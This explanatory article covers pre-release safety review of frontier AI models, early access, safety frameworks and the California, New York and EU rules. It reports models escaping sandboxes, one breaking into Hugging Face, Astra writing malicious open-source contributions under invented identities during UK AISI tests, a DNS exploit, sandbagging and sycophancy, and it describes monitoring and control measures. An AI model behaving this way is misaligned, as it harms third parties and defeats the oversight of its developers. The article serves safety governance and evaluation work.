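# Safety review before the release of frontier AI models, and early access for partners

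## What happens between training a model and releasing it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability when its developer builds it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were frontier models when they came out in 2026. Between training such a model and releasing it, developers spend some weeks, occasionally months, on a safety review. They test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, add protections, ask outside organisations to check, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

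People already use the model during the review. The developer's engineers write code with it, selected customers try it in their products, and a government laboratory may test whether it helps with cyberattacks. *Early access* means any access that people outside the company get before general release, whatever its purpose. *General release* means that anyone who accepts the terms can use the model.

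### One model's path: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and a newer version, GPT-6.2, in November. Astra is a useful example because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the stages before launch in some detail. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, known risks and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as refusal training, filters on dangerous requests, monitoring and protection against theft. Because developers write their own system cards, most of what outsiders know about Astra's early stages comes from OpenAI itself.

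During training, a developer saves versions of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. The release candidate is the checkpoint the developer intends to launch if the review approves it. Anthropic calls its checkpoints "snapshots". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Claude Mythos 5 describes how the company tests several snapshots, then judges the model on the release candidates and on the trend across training. Normally only the developer's technical staff have access to the model at this point, and security is the most important safeguard. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened controls on who could access them.

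Some versions exist only for testing. A helpful-only model is trained to answer every request, so that testers can measure what it can do without refusals affecting the results. Refusals can lower a model's score considerably. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, well under OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The 90% is an upper bound, and a helpful-only model allows a more direct measurement. Anthropic used a helpful-only model from an earlier snapshot when it asked biologists to probe Mythos 5 for help with weapons.

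The developer's own staff and systems then start using the model, a stage called internal deployment. At OpenAI, this included using Astra as a coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks by itself. Internal use could not begin until Astra passed a set of "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within what its users and developers intend. OpenAI then restricted use for a period before giving most staff access. A monitoring system tracked everything Astra did with tools and paged a human, who could stop the work.

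An earlier incident explains why these precautions are so heavy for a model that no customer has used. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*, from Gulf News, reports that OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks. Astra was not one of the models involved, but the incident shows that models can do damage while they are still being tested, so safety review needs to start before the launch date.

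OpenAI's own safety framework also required the precautions. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's has two. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It reached High in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement.

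It can be hard to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past CB-1 and short of CB-2, but called its conclusion about CB-2 "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

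External evaluators are outside organisations that get early access to a nearly finished model to measure its risks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. For two of those days, it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own evaluations. Evaluators usually reach the model through a connection to the developer's servers, so the developer keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and can cut off access. Developers may deliberately leave out other safeguards. For example, Anthropic gives some evaluators a version without harmlessness training, because testers learn little about a model's abilities if it only refuses their requests.

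Customers often have the model before launch too. An alpha tester tries an unfinished version and reports how well it works, for example by telling the developer that the model keeps stopping halfway through long tasks. An early-access partner is an organisation, usually a customer, that gets the model before general release to use it or build on it. The company behind the coding tool Devin fits that description. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it reported Astra's results on its own internal benchmark and was adding the model to its product the same day. Anthropic also published feedback from customers who had run their own tests on Fable 5. These partners normally work under contract and with the safeguards meant for launch, though those safeguards may still be unfinished.

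On launch day, OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. This was a limited release, which still counts as early access in the sense used here, although the model had been approved for release. General release was to follow within days, for most paying ChatGPT users and for developers who build on OpenAI's models. For these users, OpenAI relied on refusal training, filters, and a version of the monitoring it had first tried on its own staff. Axios reported that OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

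One model can be in limited and general release at the same time. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 is open to everyone and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Reviewers therefore have to specify which safeguards and which users their approval covers.

The stages also overlap. OpenAI's outside testers had versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, and OpenAI launched the model on 13 May. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. OpenAI was still testing GPT-5.6's safeguards while selected users had a preview of the model. UK AISI was still running experiments to understand its findings on Astra when the model's system card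 came out.

### What each group wants from early access

Two reports on Astra show how different the findings of safety testers and early-access partners can be. According to OpenAI, UK AISI gave the model hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated setting where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked open-source software projects, writing malicious contributions and inventing identities to get them accepted. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and the institute could not yet say how much that had affected its behaviour. Devin's makers told OpenAI that the videos their product records of its software tests had become noticeably easier to follow with Astra.

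Both reports on the model are honest, but a company that wants clearer test videos has no reason to build a fake internet to see what the model attacks, and a month of use by satisfied customers would not have revealed what the institute found. The two groups also want different things from the developer. Customers preparing a product want a stable version close to the final one, with as few needless refusals as possible, while evaluators want time, visible reasoning and perhaps a version that will never be sold.

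Governments check whether a model threatens national security, for instance by helping an attacker get into defended networks or make a weapon. UK AISI does this in Britain, and in the United States it is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models before release. UK AISI tested what Mythos 5 could do in cyber operations and how well its safeguards withstood attack.

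Independent researchers sometimes get early access by another route. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited them to apply, by January 2025, to build new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of how an upcoming model could cause serious harm. OpenAI stated that the programme did not replace its formal safety testing. This distinction matters when a developer announces that "researchers" had early access to a model, because researchers who choose their own questions may never study the one that the release depends on.

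### How the practice developed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. It held back the full version for fear of misuse and published one only 8% of the size. By May, MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI was calling its approach a "staged release", meaning that larger versions would follow one at a time. It released versions with 124 million parameters (the learned numbers in a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full model, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experience, describes the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

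Research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin had the full GPT-2 model before the public did. They are an early example of outside evaluators with a real part in a release decision. OpenAI said in August that their findings could still change its plan, and it published a non-commercial legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models this way. Cornell's group asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. But Middlebury's group found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

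OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse over the nine months. It is hard to know how much the staged release helped, because a model that was never very dangerous would have produced the same result. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and larger models were already public by November, so OpenAI completed the staged release partly to set an example for others. Staged release also depends on the developer keeping the unreleased weights secure. Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering it first as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

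With GPT-4, OpenAI moved outside testing to before any public release. It began recruiting experts to attack and assess the model in August 2022, about seven months before the launch in March 2023. miclchen found no statement of how long any one expert had access during that period.

Developers still largely decided at the time of launch which results were bad enough to stop it. Safety frameworks were an attempt to settle that beforehand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and a slightly different nine gave conditions for halting a deployment. Each company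 writes its own policy and can change it.

Frameworks brought more paperwork. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, such as the one from February 2026, which periodically assess the overall risk from all its models. Its system cards explain how each new model changes that assessment. System cards also now cover more than the released product. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on internal deployment, as Astra's did.

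In 2026 limited releases became common for the most capable models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Astra all went first or only to selected users. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, as increasingly large versions that were each open to everyone. Developers now release the full model at once but control who can use it and with which safeguards.

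That makes each decision to give another group access more important. Every such decision raises the questions of what must be known about the model first, who may learn it, and who may refuse access. Evaluators, customers and governments each see only part of the evidence. At OpenAI, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership, which also wants to launch, decides.

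## Deciding which kinds of access need approval

A developer has to decide whether its safety review must be complete before its own staff use the model, before anyone outside gets early access, or only before general release. It can also set a separate check at each stage. Laws and company policies on frontier models start to apply at different times, depending largely on what they count as "deploying" a model.

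Suppose a developer gives a new model to four groups in the same month. The developer's own staff use it to write code. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tests it for dangerous abilities. Twenty customers pay for access and agree to send feedback. Fifty security firms use it to find and fix software flaws. The public can't use the model yet, but under some rules it already counts as deployed.

The main frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU leave approval to the developer but require it to assess risks, publish or file documents, and follow its own safety framework. A reviewer therefore needs to know which duties begin when each group gets access.

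### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the bill, a developer deploys such a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition has no minimum number of recipients, so giving even one outside customer this access counts as deployment.

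A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system card counts as the report if it includes the required content.

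An exception covers giving a third party the model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". METR's access clearly qualifies, but the security firms' access doesn't, because they use the model to examine other software. The developer must therefore publish its transparency report by the day the first firm gets access, even if general release is months away. The exception would probably cover the firms too if they were testing the model's own safeguards by attacking them.

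It is hardest to tell whether the exception covers the 20 customers. "Evaluating" isn't limited to safety, so a customer that tries the model on sample tasks and reports bugs may well fall under the exception. But paying customers usually also want to use the model for their own work, and SB 53 has no test for which purpose is primary, or whether the developer's purpose or the customer's counts. A developer relying on the exception would be in a stronger position if its contracts barred customers from putting the model into live products. Without such a term, it is safer to publish the report before the first customer gets access.

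Giving staff the model requires no transparency report, because staff are not a third party in any ordinary sense. The law doesn't define "third party", however, and contractors could be a borderline case. A large developer's published framework must still describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the developer's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. On a quarterly schedule, staff could use a new model for most of three months before the state received a summary.

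New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's law. The governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The codified law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment as introduced, the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), has California's definition of "deploy" and the same exception, so the answers for the four groups are the same as in California.

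New York's rules on internal use differ in some ways from California's. In New York, a state office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly summaries. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and in both states the report records whether the incident involved internal use. The Assembly's text also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. That duty can apply while the model is still in training, before any of the four groups has access to it. But the statement only identifies the company and its owners, offices and contacts, so filing one doesn't show that anyone has checked the model.

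### The European Union

How the EU's AI Act applies depends on "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the Union market for the first time. According to Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a provider makes a model available when it supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The law firm Freshfields lists the European Commission's examples in its guide *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. They include access through an API (a connection to the developer's servers), a cloud service, and a copy on a customer's own machines.

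By that definition, giving access to the 20 customers or the 50 security firms counts as soon as one company in the group gets access in the EU. If all of them are in the United States, the developer has not yet placed the model on the Union market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development, but only before a model reaches the market. The developer might argue that a feedback trial is only testing, but selling access to 20 companies looks a lot like placing the model on the market. METR's work fits the exclusion better, so giving it access probably doesn't count. This is not certain, because the Act's definition, unlike California's, has no exception for evaluators.

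It is an open legal question whether use by the developer's own staff counts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes internal use for processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A coding agent that helps build the developer's products might be essential in this sense or just convenient.

Pistillo finds a more persuasive argument for coverage in Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. Under that recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. A model that engineers in a Paris office use as a coding agent, with access to tools and company code, would seem to qualify.

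But the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and systems made and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads the scientific exemption as covering only models built for that one purpose, so a model that the developer plans to sell would fall outside it. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the rules.

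Companies can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Before placing a model on the market, a company that signs must complete a full risk assessment and give the EU's AI Office a Model Report covering the model's risks, test results and safeguards. The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report without delay. Customers can therefore have the model up to about three weeks before the AI Office has the full report, but only after the company has completed the risk assessment.

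The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at "trigger points" that the developer chooses and justifies in its framework. Suggested triggers include the amount of training compute, the stage of development and user access. For example, a developer could require new tests when access expands from 50 engineers to the whole company. Pistillo also quotes a commitment to proceed with development, market release or use only if the risks are acceptable.

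The law's own requirements at this stage are less clear. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the Commission had promised guidance on duties during development, but its final guidelines contain no significant explanation of them. Providers do have one definite early duty, which is to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will, regardless of who has access to the model.

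### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the High and Critical thresholds. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how it meets the California and EU rules. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally" where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. It doesn't list those cases or define external deployment. Since the document exists to satisfy SB 53 and the AI Act, it is sensible to use those laws' definitions for the 20 customers and the 50 firms. Evaluators such as METR may help OpenAI judge a "proposed deployment", which suggests that the evaluators' own access comes before deployment and doesn't count as deployment itself.

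Under the governance framework, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable may get approval for continued development and for internal use "where applicable". The framework's wording on lighter tests is looser than the EU code's. OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for instance when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. The examples don't include giving more people access to the same model. In practice, OpenAI was stricter with Astra, requiring it to pass alignment evaluations before any internal use.

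The Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework depends on what the model can do, regardless of who has access, so a reviewer who asks only which group is getting the model could miss that it has reached the threshold.

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a Risk Report covers every model that is publicly deployed when the report is published. It also covers an internally deployed model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". This scope clause has no category for early access, and the 50 security firms and 20 customers in the example are neither the public nor Anthropic's staff. Because staff also have the model, the report could still cover it as an internal model, but only if Anthropic makes that determination.

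| Who gets the model | SB 53 and RAISE Act: transparency report | EU AI Act and code: Model Report | OpenAI's governance framework | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | No, but duties on internal use apply | Unclear | In some cases, which it doesn't list | Only if Anthropic finds significant added risk |
| METR, to measure risk | No | Probably not | Probably not | Not covered |
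| 20 paying customers, for feedback | Unclear; depends on the "primary purpose" | Yes, if any are in the EU | Probably; "externally" is undefined | Unclear |
| 50 security firms, to fix software | Yes | Yes, if any are in the EU | Yes | Unclear |

The answers are clearest for the security firms, but many of the others depend on undefined words. A developer can resolve much of this uncertainty by recording, before it opens access, who will get the model, in which country, for what purpose and on what terms. If the answer is still unclear, the developer can treat the access as a deployment, which mostly means finishing the paperwork sooner.

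### Whether to check before staff use the model

Most of these duties become strict only when outsiders get the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that this is too late, because a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even while it is still on the developer's own servers. Thieves could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model in secret, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Testing just before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the main danger is to the buyer.

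How early a check must happen depends on the danger. A developer can stop internal use or shut down a public service, but as METR points out, stopping a training run doesn't protect the weights that already exist. Theft is therefore a risk as soon as the weights are worth stealing. Testing can't prevent theft, but the results can show how much security the weights need. Misuse by insiders becomes possible when staff get access. A model can misbehave during training, before there is a finished version to test.

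METR recommends, at a minimum, testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, which would be early enough to limit misuse by most staff. For the other dangers, it recommends tighter security, internal monitoring, and forecasts of the next model's abilities. It also wants developers to disclose how they manage these risks, because the public bears some of them without knowing that the model exists. METR still considers testing before release likely to be necessary.

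A company can have a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before release, and Pistillo cites a METR finding that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. A review that starts only when a launch is near could leave a model unreviewed for most of that time.

METR made its argument in 2025 by reasoning about what could happen. The break-in at Hugging Face has since supported that argument, because OpenAI's models caused the damage without having been publicly released. But OpenAI was testing the models at the time, so testing earlier is an improvement only if the test environment is secure.

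### What earlier checks cost

OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026) covered the announcement for Fortune in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behave as intended before going ahead, but it didn't say how much would be enough.

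OpenAI slowed down because of the incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI came to that view on 7 August and then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It had previously focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, internal deployment and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and had left some other runs with tools unmonitored. The new rules also require monitoring of all evaluations with tools for models above a set level of capability. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

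OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a total. In mid-August, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for more secure environments. Safety research was waiting too, although OpenAI prioritized it, so strict controls can delay some of the work meant to make models safer. Still, OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, so the delay to that model was probably modest.

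Part of this went to rebuilding systems after a failure, so a routine check would take less. OpenAI plans to extend the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. If the new version sets a standard, which the August announcement did not, it should be clearer in advance what evidence is needed to continue a training run.

Anthropic tried a much shorter check in February 2026. It had seen very large gains in ability while training Claude Mythos Preview, which it later gave only to selected partners. It set aside 24 hours to review the model's alignment before staff could use it. The model passed, and Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February.

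A one-day delay is a small burden for a company that may use a model internally for months. In that day, reviewers can run automated tests and read a sample of the model's work, but they can't watch it carry out a week-long project or give outsiders enough time to examine it properly. Even Apollo Research's short test of Astra took three days. Passing a 24-hour review is decent evidence that a model doesn't misbehave often or openly, but weak evidence about rare or well-hidden problems.

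The two companies' experience supports using several checks that get more demanding as access widens. A day of testing may be enough before a small team uses the model under close monitoring. Giving the whole company access, or letting the model act on sensitive systems, should require longer tests as well as results from the small team's use. The full review should be complete before the first outside customer gets access, because the developer may then have to provide a transparency report in California or a Model Report in the EU.

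### The Risk Report that left out Mythos Preview

On the day staff got access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Risk Report. The report did not cover the model, and critics asked whether it should have, given the scope clause in the new policy.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence under the wording. An internal model belongs in the report only once Anthropic determines that it could add significant risk, and the company may not have reached that view after a single day. It is also unclear whether the report or the model came out first on 24 February. The critics replied that Anthropic already had reason to expect more risk, because it had arranged the special review in response to the large growth in the model's abilities. Some suspected that the timing was deliberate, which seems unlikely because Anthropic could have put the model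 clearly outside the report by waiting one more day to give it to staff.

Whatever the reason, the Risk Report's account of Anthropic's overall risk left out a much more capable model that its staff could use that day. The clause allows this because it sets no deadline for deciding whether an internal model adds significant risk. Anthropic could close the gap by committing to publish an update within a fixed number of days whenever staff get a model that clearly outperforms its public models on tests of dangerous abilities. California's quarterly summaries can partly fill such a gap, but they are confidential and go only to the state.

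## Testing a model inside the company before launch

When a kind of access needs a review, the developer's staff test what a malicious user could do with the model and how it behaves in ordinary use. These require different tests, and often different versions of the model. A biologist measuring how much the model could help with a weapon needs a helpful-only version, while someone checking whether it lies about its work needs the version that customers will get.

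OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually plain list of the checks a new ChatGPT model went through at the time. OpenAI wrote the post after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

| Check | What it involved | Could it block a launch in early 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Not formally |
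| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use | Not formally |
| Safety evaluations | Harmful requests, mostly from malicious users, and questions on topics such as suicide and health | Yes |
| Frontier risk tests | Tests of whether the model could help with severe harm, such as cyberattacks or bioweapons | Yes, as part of the safety evaluations |
| Red teaming | Staff and outsiders attack the model to look for new dangers | Yes, as part of the safety evaluations |
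| Small A/B tests | A few users get the new model, and OpenAI compares their ratings and habits with those of other users | Not formally |

OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but it mostly used those results to track progress. After the GPT-4o update, it promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's impression. By 2026 it had behaviour tests that could block a model, including the alignment evaluations that Astra had to pass before staff could use it.

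The A/B test comes after the safety checks for a good reason: it puts the model in front of members of the public.

### Choosing which versions to test

Developers often keep training a model while testers work on it. If biologists spend several weeks testing a checkpoint, the developer may have trained the model further by the time they finish, and their results will then apply to a version that won't be released. Waiting for the release candidate avoids this problem but leaves little time for slow tests, and a bad result at that point could delay the launch.

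As a compromise, Anthropic gave biologists an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5 and based its overall judgement on the release candidates and the trend across training. If a release candidate scores about the same as the earlier snapshot on automated biology tests, the biologists' findings probably still hold. If it scores much higher, the developer should repeat the study or assume that the model has become more dangerous.

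This reasoning works better for abilities than for behaviour. A little training late in development can change how a model treats its users without affecting its chemistry scores. OpenAI had separately tested many of the changes in its GPT-4o update, and each had looked beneficial, but together they may have caused the model to flatter users.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only staff use them. An existing model comes back under review when OpenAI changes the conditions of its use so much that the old reports no longer apply, for example by releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Small updates are also reviewed if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear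 cases.

Those triggers concern severe harm, so they would probably not have applied to the GPT-4o update. A reviewer needs a broader rule. After any further training, it makes sense to rerun the automated tests of ability and behaviour, which take few resources to run. The slow expert studies need repeating only if those scores change noticeably or the new training covered their subject. A new filter, tool or set of standing instructions calls for new safeguard tests even when the weights stay the same.

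Developers also change their tests. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and it published Astra's results on the new versions. Comparing a later model with Astra requires using the same version of each test, so a review should record which versions it used.

### Measuring dangerous capabilities

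These tests aim to estimate how much a determined attacker could get out of the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, testers use a version that almost never refuses, the most powerful settings, and the best available scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should fine-tune the model too, because attackers could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

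Most of the routine work is automated testing, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". OpenAI decides in advance which score on each test would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can then order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or weeks of probing by experts, to check whether the scores were misleading.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive first. It also considers how good the test was, so a score alone doesn't determine its conclusion.

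A low score can be misleading if the model is sandbagging, or doing worse on a test than it would in real use. Under OpenAI's framework, testers can either find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability, much as OpenAI did when it counted Astra's refusals on biology questions as correct answers.

### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger of such harm significantly worse, while one at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger.

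| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat with connected equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
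| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model rated High in any of the three areas needs stronger security. If the area is biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model. Before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model itself acting in ways nobody intended. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objected in April 2025 that only cybersecurity triggers this last requirement. The critic also thought the framework committed OpenAI to little because it didn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards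 work.

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework doesn't contain that standard. OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity before the company updated its framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, and it launched Astra two days later. OpenAI had promised a revised framework in August, but the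 April 2025 version still appears to be the newest, since OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November.

OpenAI was right to act on "cannot rule out", because waiting for certainty would have left a very capable model under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks. But an outsider can't determine from the framework whether development should have stopped altogether. OpenAI specified new controls, and the framework has no standard to compare them with.

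OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A High model released next year may therefore have weaker safeguards than one released now.

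### When a model outgrows the tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Developers have mostly used these tests to show that a model is safe enough, because a model that fails easy questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon. If a model answers all the questions correctly, the test can't show whether it could give that guidance.

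Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its judgement now rested on trends and on reports from its own staff, and that it had found oversights in its process late. Trends can show whether a new model continues the pace of earlier ones or exceeds it. Staff who work with the model every day can notice abilities that no test covers.

Trends and staff judgments are both weaker evidence than a good test. A trend can't show where the danger begins, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds up their work. Staff also want their employer's model to succeed. Some thresholds still depend on this kind of evidence. It is hard to see how OpenAI could compare a model with a mid-career engineer without asking the researchers who use it.

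If a test is saturated and nobody has a harder one ready, the cautious course is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The developer will have added some unnecessary safeguards if that turns out to be wrong. Relying on staff opinion to classify the model as below the threshold is much riskier, especially close to launch, when there is little time to repeat any work if someone finds an oversight.

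### Testing the safeguards

Testers now need the model as users will get it, with its safeguards switched on. The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to list the ways severe harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure those safeguards and how well they must perform.

The right test depends on what the developer relies on to prevent harm. If it relies on refusals, testers should try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. If it relies on monitoring, they should check whether reviewers catch attackers before they do serious damage. If it plans to give the model only to trusted people, it has to check who those people are. If the concern is that the model might misbehave on its own, the developer might argue that human oversight would stop it in time or that it lacks access to the systems it would need, and testers can try to disprove each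 claim.

OpenAI now has groups of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environments it uses for research, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞 on the company's November safety document. The report also describes a real escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training exercise exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

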